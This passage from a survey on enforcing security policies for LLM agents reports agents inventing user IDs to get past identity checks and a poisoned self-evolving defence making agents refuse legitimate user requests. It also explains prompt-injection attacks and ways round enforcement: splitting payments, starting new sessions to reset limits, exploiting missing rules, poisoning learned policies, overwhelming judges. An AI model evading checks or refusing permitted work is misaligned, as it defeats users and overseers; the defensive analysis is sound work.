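The first two make *T* equal to 1,100, which contradicts the third, so the checker rejects the transfer. A rule that only capped each transfer at £1,000 would allow it and any number of similar transfers afterwards. To enforce the daily limit, the checker has to store the day's total and update it whenever a transfer goes ahead.

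Many systems use a constraint solver for this test. The solver takes a set of logical and arithmetical statements and either finds values that make them all true or proves that no such values exist. Checking a single payment doesn't require a solver, since a line of code can add two numbers and compare the result with 1,000. Solvers become useful when many rules interact or when a developer wants to know how a policy would treat every possible request.

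It is safer to have the solver check whether any values that fit the action would break a rule, and to approve the action only if the solver proves that none would. If the solver checks only whether some values would satisfy the rules, and the agent's statement left out the amount, it could pick £100, find no contradiction and approve the transfer. Both checks lead to the same decision when the action fixes every value.

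The proof that the daily total never exceeds £1,000 uses induction, like the one for Alice's toy program. The total starts at zero. A refused transfer doesn't change it, and an allowed transfer leaves it at or below the limit. The total therefore stays within the limit for any sequence of proposals, whatever emails prompted them.

### A proof-constrained agent

In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result for a framework called Executable Proof-Constrained Action. The agent must write each action in one of a few permitted formats, and the framework rejects anything else. The Z3 solver then checks the action against the current state and the rules. The agent may attach its own proof that the action is safe, but the framework ignores it and builds the logical statement that Z3 checks from the action's arguments. This prevents an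 agent from proving that one action is safe and then carrying out another.

The theorem says that if the system starts in a state that satisfies the rules, every state it reaches will also satisfy them. It rests on three assumptions:

- Every action passes through the checker.
- The agent cannot change the rules, the solver or the record of the current state.
- Each action does exactly what its logical statement describes, with no other relevant effects.

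The last assumption is reasonable for a bank transfer with a fixed amount. It is much harder to justify for a shell command, because the statement would have to describe everything the command might do.

Wu and colleagues make no favourable assumptions about the language model. They assume that it knows the rules and is trying to break them. Their main test used 90 sequences of actions around a daily limit of 500 yuan. In 30 of them the agent tried to get past the limit with several smaller transfers, in another 30 it tried to change the limit or its own privileges, and the last 30 were harmless payments. One of the six models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced no valid actions. The results for the other five were:

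| Type of check | Attacks blocked | Harmless payments blocked | Average time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rules without memory | 50% for four models, 98.3% for one | 0% | 0.001 ms |
| Language-model judge | 43.3% to 100% | 0% to 6.7% | 15.2 seconds |
| Constraint solver | 100% | 0% | 0.44 ms |

The paper labels the share of attacks blocked as "accuracy", but its other figures are consistent only if this number is a percentage of the 60 attacks. The 0.44 milliseconds cover only the solver's work, whereas the judge's time includes writing its whole answer. A complete check would take longer than 0.44 milliseconds, though the solver is still far faster than the judge.

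The perfect score is unsurprising because the agent had only two or three types of action available in each attack, and the rules covered all of them. An attack could succeed only by doing something the checker was programmed to refuse. The result suggests that the software works as designed, but it doesn't measure how the framework would handle an attack that the rule writers had not anticipated. Wu and colleagues describe the experiments as illustrations of the mechanism, not as a representative benchmark.

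Their other test was a single run of 12 steps, in which Kimi K2.5 tried to move confidential data from an internal network to the public internet. The agent read the data, but a rule then stopped it from switching to the public network. After more of its actions were blocked, it concluded that the goal was impossible and stopped.

The payment rules also show how easily a policy can leave a gap. The paper's worked proof uses two rules: the total sent may not exceed the daily limit, and the limit may differ from 500 only if the agent's privilege level is at least 10. The agent starts at level 1. If it could raise its own level to 10, it could raise the limit and send any amount without breaking either rule. The tested system has another rule that forbids this. Without that rule, the theorem would still be true, but it would not prevent overspending. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their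 proof excludes only violations of the written rules, and that an agent could exploit a missing one.

### Rules about the order of actions

Some rules depend on the order of events instead of a running total. For example, a shop's customer service agent should confirm who a customer is before it opens their order. Temporal logic can express this in one line:

*G (read_order → O authenticated)*

*G* means "at every step" and *O* means "at some point up to now". The formula means that whenever the agent reads an order, it has already authenticated the customer.

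A small automaton can enforce this rule. It starts in the "not authenticated" state, where it blocks any request to read an order, and moves to "authenticated" when the customer passes the identity check. It stores only its current state, so the check stays fast however long the trace becomes.

Blocking works here because the violation would happen at a specific step. It doesn't work for a rule such as "every refund is eventually followed by a receipt". The agent could always send the receipt later, so no action ever breaks the rule. A checker that can only refuse actions also cannot make the agent send the receipt.

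*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces rules about the sequence of actions while the model is still writing its tool call. The full rule for the shop also requires that the order exists and belongs to the authenticated customer, which Agent-C checks in the shop's records. If a constraint solver finds that the call would break a rule, Agent-C makes the model rewrite the part that caused the problem. Commercial models don't give outside software enough access to the writing process for this, so Agent-C asks them for a new call instead.

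The tests used τ-bench, a simulation of customer service at a shop and an airline. Agent-C increased conformance with the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Kamath and colleagues count a task as completed only if the agent also followed the rules, so part of this increase may reflect fewer violations.

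Full conformance means that the agents followed the rules as written. In the shop's example, a customer can prove their identity by giving an email address, so anyone who knows that address can pass the check and ask about the customer's orders. Agent-C would correctly report that the agent had followed the rule.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a simpler language, in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money (the trigger) and the recipient is not a family member (the condition), it must ask the user to confirm the transfer (the response). A rule can also stop the action, substitute another one, or ask a language model to reconsider it. The last option relies on a model's judgement again, so enforcing the rule no longer guarantees a safe outcome.

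AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe actions in tests of agents that run code, and added only milliseconds of delay. Kamath and colleagues compared it with Agent-C on agents built from open-weight models. Average conformance was 37.8% without a defence, 73.8% with a guard based on a language model, 82.3% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. One reason they give is that AgentSpec's rules cannot refer to the data behind a tool, such as who owns an order. A checker will miss violations that its rule language cannot express, even if it enforces every rule perfectly.

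### When the facts are uncertain

All these rules need definite facts, but some facts come from unreliable tools. For example, a program that detects personal data might report a 45% chance that a file contains any. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, point out that existing enforcement systems have to convert such a probability into a yes or a no. One of these systems, VeriGuard, generates policy code and formally verifies it. This verification can show that the code matches its specification, but not that the specification forbids the right actions or that the detector's answer is correct.

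Their own verifier keeps the probabilities and calculates an upper bound on the risk that an action breaks the policy. In their example, an agent removes sensitive information from file A, combines the result with file B and tries to send everything to an outside company. File A has a 90% chance of being sensitive, file B has a 20% chance, and the redaction tool fails 10% of the time.

If these events were independent, the risk of a leak would be

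*0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 − (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.272*

But they may not be independent. The tool might fail only on files that are sensitive, and those failures might occur only when file B is harmless. The worst case is then

*min(0.9, 0.1) + 0.2 = 0.3*

A policy that blocks transfers with a risk of 30% or more would block this one under the second calculation but allow it under the first. Assuming independence can be far more misleading in longer runs. If an agent applies a redaction tool with a 10% failure rate to the same file twice, multiplying the failure rates gives a risk of 1%. But the tool may well miss the same information both times, which would leave the risk at 10%.

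An exact calculation of the worst case quickly becomes too slow, because the number of combinations doubles with every additional fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster approximation and prove that it never underestimates the worst-case risk if the input probabilities are right. It can overestimate the risk, so it may block a harmless action. On two collections of agent traces, the calculation took 221 and 303 milliseconds on average. The researchers generated the probabilities at random and left out the more complex traces, for which they could not compute an exact answer to compare with.

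The guarantee assumes that attackers cannot affect how often the tools fail. If the calculation includes a prompted auditor, an attacker who adapts the planted text might make the auditor miss more attacks than it did in tests, and the upper bound would then be wrong.

Worst-case risk also adds up over long runs. If an agent combines 50 files that each have a 2% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case risk that the result is sensitive is 100%, because the cases in which each file is sensitive might never overlap. The verifier would then block every attempt to send the result, unless the developer knew enough about how the files are related to rule this out.

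### Cedar and Amazon's agents

Companies can already buy this type of enforcement. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, made it generally available for agents in March 2026, according to its announcement *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks every call against policies written in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed. The gateway allows a call only if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it. For example, a shop could permit refunds below $500 but forbid them for orders more than 90 days old.

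Cedar policies contain no loops and store no data between requests, which makes them easy to translate into logical formulas. A developer can then prove facts about a policy before any agent uses it. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a rule that applies only if a customer's tier is both "Gold" and "Platinum". Analyzing the policy proves that this rule can never permit anything, so its author probably meant "or".

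The analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. Suppose the original permits a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited-edition products. A developer edits the exception so that it applies only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. This narrows the exception, so the new policy permits more discounts, even though the added condition looks stricter. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. The analysis detects this and also proves that the edit doesn't change which refunds the policy allows. Testing sample requests might reveal the new discounts, but it could never prove that refunds are unaffected.

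These proofs concern the policy, but the software that applies it must also be correct. The Cedar project says it designed its language for formal verification and rigorously checks its software with differential random testing, which feeds the same random inputs to two versions of a program and compares the results. This testing can reveal differences between a verified model and the code customers run, but it cannot prove there are none.

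Ordinary Cedar policies check only the current request. They can cap each transfer at £1,000 but cannot add up a day's transfers. AWS therefore created Dogwood, an extension that can refer to earlier events, count them and add up their values. AWS's *Temporal policies* shows a rule that lets an agent sell shares only if, within the past hour, someone approved a sale of the same stock and the same number of shares.

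Dogwood keeps a separate history for each session, and the program that calls the gateway chooses the session's identifier. A new session starts with an empty history, so if the agent sends £700 in one session and £400 in another, both transfers can pass a £1,000 limit. A developer who wants a true daily limit has to keep the agent from starting new sessions or store the total elsewhere. The program that assigns sessions is therefore part of the trusted base.

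Simultaneous requests can also defeat a running total. InfoQ (2026) describes AWS's example of three $2,000 transfers that arrive together under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requests denies the third. The induction for the daily limit avoided this problem by assuming that the checker finishes one transfer before considering the next.

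Cedar's analysis tools don't support Dogwood's conditions on earlier events. A developer who adds a rule with such a condition can enforce the daily limit but can no longer use those tools to prove how the complete policy treats every request.

### Do the rules cover the attacks?

A policy may be consistent and perfectly enforced but still fail to forbid what an attacker wants to do. *Why Formal Monitors Fail* (Zhang, 2026) measured how often this happens with a set of eight temporal rules derived automatically from 847 recorded attacks on GPT-4o-mini in AgentDojo's banking and office applications. Each rule matches one type of event followed within five steps by a particular tool call, such as a balance check followed by a transfer.

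Zhang then ran the same set of attacks against eight models and measured recall, the share of attacks that the rules detected. He also calculated an upper bound on the recall that any eight rules of this kind could achieve for each model:

| Model | Upper bound | Measured recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-chat | 98% | 75% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 50% |
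| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27% | 6% |

The bound comes from a simple argument. Suppose attacks follow distinct patterns, and let *p₁* be the share that follow the most common pattern, *p₂* the share that follow the next most common, and so on. If each rule catches exactly one pattern, *n* rules can catch at most

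*p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ*

With 100 equally common patterns, for example, eight rules could catch at most 8% of attacks. Zhang concludes that a fixed set of rules works well only when a model's hijacked behaviour is repetitive. In his results, recall falls steadily as the behaviour becomes more varied.

The mathematics is correct if each rule catches only one pattern, but a real rule can catch many. A hijacked agent might check a balance, look up an account or read a profile before it sends money to an attacker. Zhang's method treats each sequence as a different pattern. A single rule against transfers to unknown accounts would stop all of them, because it ignores the earlier steps. Two temporal rules can also be joined with "and" into one longer rule, so the number of rules doesn't limit what a policy can cover.

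The bound requires measuring the variety of patterns across all attacks, but Zhang's method section says he took patterns only from attacks that the monitor had missed. For GPT-4o-mini, he reports that one pattern accounts for 96% of attacks. If that means 96% of the missed attacks, one more rule could raise recall from 69% to almost 99%, provided it didn't cause too many false alarms. Zhang had to switch off two of the original eight rules because they caused too many.

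The figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash don't match either. Zhang sorted its 135 missed attacks into seven groups of six to nine each, with 81 left ungrouped. The seven groups and one more attack make up 55 of the 135, or about 41%, but the reported bound is 27%. Counting each ungrouped attack as its own pattern would also make the attacks look much more varied than his published measure does. The model's hijacked behaviour may well be unusually varied, but the 27% bound is unreliable.

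Zhang also derived new rules from Gemini's own attacks, but they did not improve recall. He presents this as confirmation of the theorem, but the theorem cannot explain it, because even the lower bound of 27% is well above the measured 6%. The method for finding rules may be at fault, or the limit on false alarms may have excluded the useful ones.

Zhang's eight rules allow everything that doesn't match an attack pattern. Many other policies deny everything they don't explicitly permit. A list of known billers, as in Dongol's banking example, blocks payments to an attacker's own account, however the attacker persuades the agent. Zhang claims that his bound also applies to lists of permitted behaviour, but his proof doesn't cover them. Such lists don't rely on attack patterns, so the number of patterns doesn't limit how many attacks they can stop.

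The two approaches also fail differently when a developer forgets a rule. An AgentSpec rule does nothing until its trigger occurs, so an action that no rule mentions goes ahead, and the developer may learn of the gap only after an attack. Cedar blocks any action that no rule mentions. This can stop an agent from finishing a legitimate task, but the user will probably notice and the developer can add a rule.

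Denying by default doesn't help if the permissions are too broad. For example, the lists of permitted tools that Sharma and colleagues tested didn't restrict the arguments passed to those tools. An agent that has to pay new suppliers needs broader permissions than a short list of known billers.

Proving that a rule is enforced therefore doesn't show that the rules block every attack. If the agent has already sent £700 of its £1,000 daily limit, a planted instruction could still make it send £300 to an attacker. The checker would correctly approve the payment, and the theorem about the daily total would still hold.

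## Who writes the policy, and what do the proofs leave out?

A developer can choose a daily payment limit once and enforce it for every task. But users usually tell the agent what they want in a sentence, such as "pay this invoice" or "refund what they sent me". Before code can enforce that sentence, a developer or a language model has to translate it into a policy, or software has to learn one from past runs. Any proof about the enforcement then applies to that policy, even if the policy doesn't match what the user meant.

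### A refund rule that is valid but wrong

In an example from *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026), a user asks a banking agent to refund a particular account "for what they've sent me". Claude Opus 5 receives this request, descriptions of the bank's tools and a list of available constraints, and selects a policy. In simplified form, the policy is:

```
allow get_most_recent_transactions
allow send_money if recipient = the account in the request
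```

This stops an injection from sending money to any other account. But the user wanted to return what the account's owner had sent, and the policy doesn't limit the amount. A complete rule would be closer to this:

```
allow send_money if recipient = the account in the request
    and amount = the sum received from that account
    and the agent has not already refunded it
```

If the account's owner had sent £1 with a planted instruction to refund £1,000, the checker would have approved the larger payment. Claude Opus 5 couldn't add the missing condition because the system's banking constraints can't use values the agent discovers during the run. For the same reason, when a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the policy doesn't restrict who gets paid.

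Software can check that a policy is grammatical and that its rules don't contradict each other, and the first refund policy would pass both tests. Finding the gap requires comparing the policy with the original sentence. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that a translator may omit a clause, add a rule with no basis in the text or misrepresent a condition. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), the serious errors included missing prohibitions and incomplete conditions. Models had more trouble interpreting the text than writing the code.

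A formal proof doesn't catch a misread request if its specification comes from the same reading. *VeriGuard* (2025) derives both its policy code and the constraints for verifying that code from natural language. If the model overlooks the amount in a request when it writes both, the proof succeeds and the policy still allows any amount.

Another possible check is to translate the formal rule back into English and compare it with the original. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) found that this detected 26 of the 31 errors left in its translations, or 24 when the judge came from a different model family. The missed errors were dropped conditions or wrong objects in translations that stayed close to the original wording. The refund policy has this kind of error.

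### Rules written in advance

Planted text cannot influence a rule that a developer wrote before the agent started. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) uses four such rules for all tasks. One targets cases where unfiltered outside information triggers a sensitive write or execution tool. A rule this broad doesn't require translating each request into a policy, but it can interfere with legitimate work, such as paying an invoice that arrived by email.

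More specific rules take more effort to write. Hong and colleagues produced an 88-rule policy in English for an agent that handles medical records, but wrote code for only 23 of the rules. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses language models to translate the same policy into Cedar. One model writes the rules, ordinary software rejects any with syntax errors or contradictions, and other model calls judge whether the rules match the English text.

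Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded runs against the new rules. On ordinary medical tasks, the rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues attribute this to better coverage of the 88 rules, but did not measure how many tasks an agent could still complete. An agent that can almost never update a record would be of little use to a hospital. However, the replay may exaggerate this problem. The rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before writing, and an agent in a recorded run can't do this after a refusal.

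Policies that are too strict can also reduce security. Mondl and colleagues report from their field tests that developers disable the protection entirely when policies are too narrow.

### A new policy for each task

The three language models tested in *Only What You've Signed up For* took an average of five to nine seconds to write a policy for a single request, at a cost of about one to four cents. The study compared their policies with ones that people had checked and revised over several rounds, enforcing both with the same software, CoDA. The attacker could try up to 100 texts in each scenario. No attack succeeded under the revised policies. Under the models' own policies, attacks succeeded in about 10% of banking scenarios and in none of the scenarios from the other three AgentDojo applications.

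The models wrote these policies before the agent had read any untrusted text, so an attacker could exploit an existing gap in a policy but not create a new one.

The policy can't be completed in advance when the request refers to something the agent has yet to read. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the policy can allow only a search for that email. The list calls for summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to Slack, so the agent then needs permission to do both. One of those emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If a model updates the policy after reading this email, it may add permission to forward the inbox, and the checker would then allow the attack while enforcing the policy correctly.

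Progent uses a constraint solver to limit this risk. Let *A(P)* be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. When the model proposes a new policy *P′*, the solver checks whether

*A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*

If the new policy allows nothing that the old one did not, Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise, the update needs approval. The set of allowed calls therefore cannot grow without approval, even if an injection completely controls the model that writes the updates.

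This doesn't guarantee that the remaining permissions are the right ones. An injection could persuade the model to remove a permission that the user's task needs, and the solver would accept the change. The approver can also make mistakes. Only 6% of updates in AgentDojo needed approval, so a person could realistically review them all, but they would have to distinguish Alice's to-do list from the attacker's request.

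With GPT-4o as both agent and policy writer, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 2.5% of the time with Progent's initial policy alone. The rate fell to 1.0% when Progent accepted every update automatically, and to zero when a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion. The low rate under automatic approval suggests that the injections rarely misled the policy writer. But AgentDojo's standard attacks target the agent, and an attacker who knew about Progent could target the policy writer instead.

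### Rules learned from past runs

*Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) presents SED, which starts with no rules. A judge model reviews each finished run, and if it finds the run harmful, another model writes a rule for later tasks. Nobody has to write a policy by hand, but SED learns from an attack only after it has happened, and the attacker can influence what it learns.

Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, tested this with a single injection that made an agent add an outsider to a private Slack channel. SED correctly identified the run as harmful, but the rule it learned was too broad. The agent completed all 50 attempts at legitimate membership and invitation tasks before the attack, but only 18 (36%) afterwards. It still did unrelated tasks as well as before, and the original injection failed in all 60 further attempts.

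The poisoning works only if the first injection succeeds. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 resisted the injections, so SED had no harmful run to learn from. More direct attempts to corrupt SED's judge or its stored rules also failed. But SED can learn rules that are too strict even without an attacker, because its judge classified some harmless actions, such as adding a colleague, as harmful.

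Noor and Jiang tried two remedies. One gives the rule-writing model a similar but harmless example alongside the attack. The other tests each new rule against generated legitimate requests and narrows it if it is too broad. They compared both with a fresh set of poisoned runs on two agents:

| | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---:|---:|
| Legitimate tasks completed after poisoning | 52% | 44% |
| With a harmless example | 82% | 72% |
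| With a test for broad rules | 88% | 60% |

Neither remedy restored the original 100%. SED relies on the agent to apply its rules, and in some of the remaining failures the agent refused the user's own requests even though the rule correctly exempted them.

*ActGov* (2026) also learns from past runs, but the language model only proposes rules. The system uses harmless runs to find rules that are too strict and successful attacks to find missing conditions. It deploys a set of rules only if a solver proves that the set preserves security properties that someone still has to choose in advance.

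### What a review of 38 studies found

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents, and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. Its main evidence comes from Planetarium, a benchmark for translating descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal language. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were well formed but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%.

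These figures are only a rough guide to how well current models write security policies. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a PDDL problem must describe a complete starting situation and goal, whereas a policy may need only a few restrictions. In another study in the review, 44.4% to 86.11% of translations into temporal logic were correct, depending on how the system resolved ambiguities. Asking users what they mean may therefore prevent many errors.

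Even under a correct policy, an agent can fail to finish its task. Sah, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, tested enforcement on τ-bench, the simulated shop and airline that Kamath and colleagues used to test Agent-C. Enforcement blocked up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. Agents that completed tasks unsafely did so mainly by inventing user IDs to get past the identity check.

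The 5% reflects more than the effect of blocking. An agent that invents an identifier would not have completed the task safely without enforcement either, and both models tested, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, are small. With Agent-C, GPT-5 followed every rule on τ-bench and completed more tasks than it did without enforcement. A capable agent that gets a chance to correct a blocked call may therefore complete about as many tasks with enforcement as without it.

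Dantas and colleagues graded the evidence for nine main claims on GRADE, a four-level scale from medicine. They gave seven the lowest grade, "Very Low", which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. These seven include the PDDL figures and the low rate of safe completion under enforcement, and each rests on only one or two studies in narrow domains. They gave "Moderate" to the other two claims, that no agent scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark and that models usually produce well-formed temporal logic.

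The grading was lenient because the review started every claim at "High", whereas GRADE normally starts observational studies at "Low". Only one person chose the original 38 studies, and when three of the review's authors screened the results of a repeated search, they found ten relevant papers that the first search had missed.

### The rest of the trusted base

A guarantee about a running agent depends on more than a correct policy. It also requires trust in:

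- The enforcement code. A bug in the policy engine or solver can let a forbidden call through. Mondl and colleagues' software blocks the action if the engine reports an error, but this doesn't help if the engine returns the wrong answer.
- The routing of actions. Every action has to pass through the checker. Progent can run as a proxy between an agent and its external tools, which requires no change to the agent's code, but the agent's built-in tools bypass the proxy.
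- The description of each tool. A model that writes a policy relies on the tools' names and descriptions. On Agent Security Bench, Progent reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the remaining failures involved attackers' tools that closely resembled legitimate ones. Rules from people who knew which tools to trust reduced the rate to zero.
- The planner, for some guarantees. The daily payment limit holds even if the planner is hostile. But CaMeL and Dongol's theorems protect a plan from interference, and if the planner has misread the request, they protect the wrong plan.

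The user is also part of the trusted base. Shi and colleagues assume the user's request is honest, and acknowledge that an ambiguous request or a careless approval can give the agent more permissions than it needs.

### Harm through text alone

Even if all these components worked perfectly, the assistant in Barracuda's invoice example could still give an employee false payment details. The employee makes the payment, so the agent never proposes a transfer for the checker to block. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks on an agent's text output from Progent's scope, and Mondl and colleagues note that Cedar can deny tool calls but not conversation.

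Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. For example, planted text might lead a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product over a better one. The user asked for a purchase and the product is a valid choice, so no rule forbids buying it.

A policy can limit text in some ways. CoDA can stop a travel agent from recommending a hotel whose name appears only in untrusted reviews. In *Environment Steering* (2026), a user asks for a summary of a patient's recent visit, and a language model writes a rule that the answer must not refer to other patients.

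Such rules restrict what an answer mentions, but they don't ensure that it is true. A summary could name the right patient and still report the wrong drug dose. Even a faithful summary can mislead, because it will repeat an email's false statement that a supplier has changed its bank account. Code could check the new account number against a trusted record, but there may be no such record for a claim that a meeting is cancelled or a payment is urgent.

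### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

AI safety researchers disagree more generally about how much of the world anyone can specify. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining three components: a world model that describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks each output against the specification before the output takes effect.

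Nora Ammann, one of the paper's authors, defends the approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Critics object that a model of the world is never complete. Ammann replies that it doesn't have to be, as long as it errs on the side of caution. A model that only gives an upper bound of 50 degrees for a temperature can support a safety proof without predicting the exact temperature.

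Ammann applies this to machines that synthesise DNA. A critic had argued that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body. Ammann instead proposes rejecting any virus with a protein that could help it enter a human cell. This would also reject some useful gene therapies. In a comment on her post, Steve Omohundro, her co-author on the paper, suggests a simpler rule, under which a safety board lists the permitted sequences and the machine makes nothing else. The proof then only has to show that the machine follows the list, and the board has to judge which sequences are safe.

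Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the authors drafted the paper, calls the approach "vaporware". Another commenter replies that the paper was less than a year old and that several projects had funding to test its ideas. Hatfield-Dodds also objects that advocates point to well-understood, closed domains when they discuss feasibility, but to the dangers of current and near-future AI when they argue for the approach's importance. He thinks monitoring is a good idea, but pointless for anyone who believes they already have a guarantee. Ammann answers that the guarantee applies to the world model, and a monitor can switch to a more cautious system when reality departs from that model.

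Some critics also think the advocates are promising a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé replies that a specification can instead set a limit on the probability of harm. This makes the goal more realistic, but someone still has to define harm and justify the probabilities.

The sides come closest to agreement about natural language. One commenter asks how anyone could specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology. Ammann concedes that the approach is poorly suited to making chatbots safe, because language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. She thinks it suits electricity grids, supply chains and secure software better.

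An agent that reads email has both kinds of problem. Its tool calls have fixed names and arguments, so a checker can enforce precise rules on them, as Cedar already does. But the user's request and the agent's answer are in natural language. Omohundro expects AI to make formal proofs much easier to produce, and Claude Code has already helped with Dongol's proofs. But easier proofs would not have fixed the refund policy, because the error was in the specification, which didn't limit the amount.

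## How do prompted auditors and verified checks compare, and what do they add to each other?

A prompted auditor might have caught the £1,000 refund that the policy let through, because a model that reads the request and the transaction history can notice that the account's owner had sent only £1. A verified check can also block an action that planted text has persuaded an auditor to approve, because the text has no effect on code that compares an account number with a list.

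| | Prompted auditor | Verified check |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of claim | A success rate on the attacks tested | A proof that forbidden actions never run, under stated assumptions |
| Attacks covered | Any that the model recognises, including ones no rule mentions | Any wording, but only actions the policy forbids |
| Dependence on the model | High: a new judge or prompt can change the score | None during the check, though a model may have written the policy |
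| Vague requests | Can weigh the context, but often misjudges consent | Needs a precise rule |
| Cost per action | Usually a model call and a delay of seconds | Usually microseconds to milliseconds |
| Effect on utility | False alarms, which vary with the judge | Blocks legitimate steps that the policy left out |
| Manner of failure | A wrong verdict that is hard to predict, or no verdict | A repeatable gap in the policy, or a false assumption |

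In *Jev-Guard*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) timed both kinds of check. Explicit rules took 0.01 milliseconds per review on average, while a small trained classifier took 74.5 milliseconds to judge whether to permit an action. Review took 1.33 seconds per task with the classifier and 4.80 seconds with a generative judge, but the agent completed fewer normal tasks with the classifier.

A judge can also fail to answer. In an experiment in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026), a judge model gave no readable verdict on 12 of 18 tool calls, and the software blocked all 12. A later replay with a 2,048-token limit produced readable verdicts for all 18, which suggests that the judge had used up its original 256-token limit while reasoning. Attackers may cause such failures on purpose. *From Shield to Target* (2026) studies denial-of-service attacks on guardrails that reason before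 they decide.

Verified code avoids these problems but still needs accurate facts. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed recorded attacks through monitors for temporal rules, such as "no deletion without an earlier approval". A monitor with a machine-checked core flagged 347 of 483 attack chains, the same ones that two other monitors flagged. The proof rules out certain bugs in the monitor but doesn't supply facts missing from the trace. AgentDojo's logs contain no approvals, so the rules treated every risky type of action as a violation and fired on 29.3% of harmless runs. More precise rules checked where a payee's details came from, but one planted line defeated a naive version in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Linking each value to the tool call that produced it fixed this weakness.

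Neither a prompted auditor nor a verified check can detect certain violations by judging each action separately, unless it also raises false alarms. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) proves this for some rules about the purpose of an action, where a violation appears only when two runs are compared. Violations of noninterference also appear only in such a comparison. Nine language-model judges almost always approved an example when they saw one action at a time, but flagged it when they saw both runs together.

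### Why published scores don't give a ranking

LlamaFirewall let 1.7% of AgentDojo attacks succeed and FIDES let none succeed, but the two tests used different agents and attacks, so the results don't show which is safer.

Scores for a single defence also vary. CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks in its original evaluation, according to Singh and Srinivasa, but 29.9% of the harmless ones in *SecureClaw*'s adaptation. Scores depend partly on the policy being enforced. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* tested two policies on the same GPT-4o agent with the same enforcement system. The agent completed 33.2% of harmless tasks under FIDES's policy and 62.5% under one that tracks where data came from.

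AgentDojo's tasks also favour defences that fix a plan in advance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it learns more, and introduced 60 tasks that all require this. A GPT-4o agent completed 53.3% of the new tasks without a defence, 6.7% with Progent and none with CaMeL. It completed 30.0% with DRIFT, which makes a plan in advance but uses a model to review departures from it.

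### Both kinds of defence on the same tasks

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, compared prompted models, code and a combination of the two. Their own system, ToolFence, has a model write permissions from the user's request, and ordinary code checks each call against them. If a call needs a permission that the model left out, a separate judge can grant it. These are the results with Qwen3-max as the agent:

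| Defence | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | Harmless AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentLAB attacks that succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 21.2% | 66.3% | 76.3% |
| PromptArmor | 0.8% | 63.2% | 60.3% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 43.1% | 35.2% |
| ToolFence | 0.0% | 64.3% | 29.4% |

PromptArmor, which prompts a model to find and remove injections, seems clearly preferable to CaMeL on AgentDojo because it stops nearly as many attacks and reduces utility much less. On AgentLAB, whose attacks unfold over many steps, PromptArmor prevents only about a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, while CaMeL prevents more than half. The combined system did best, but its designers ran the comparison, and the attacks were not adapted to it.

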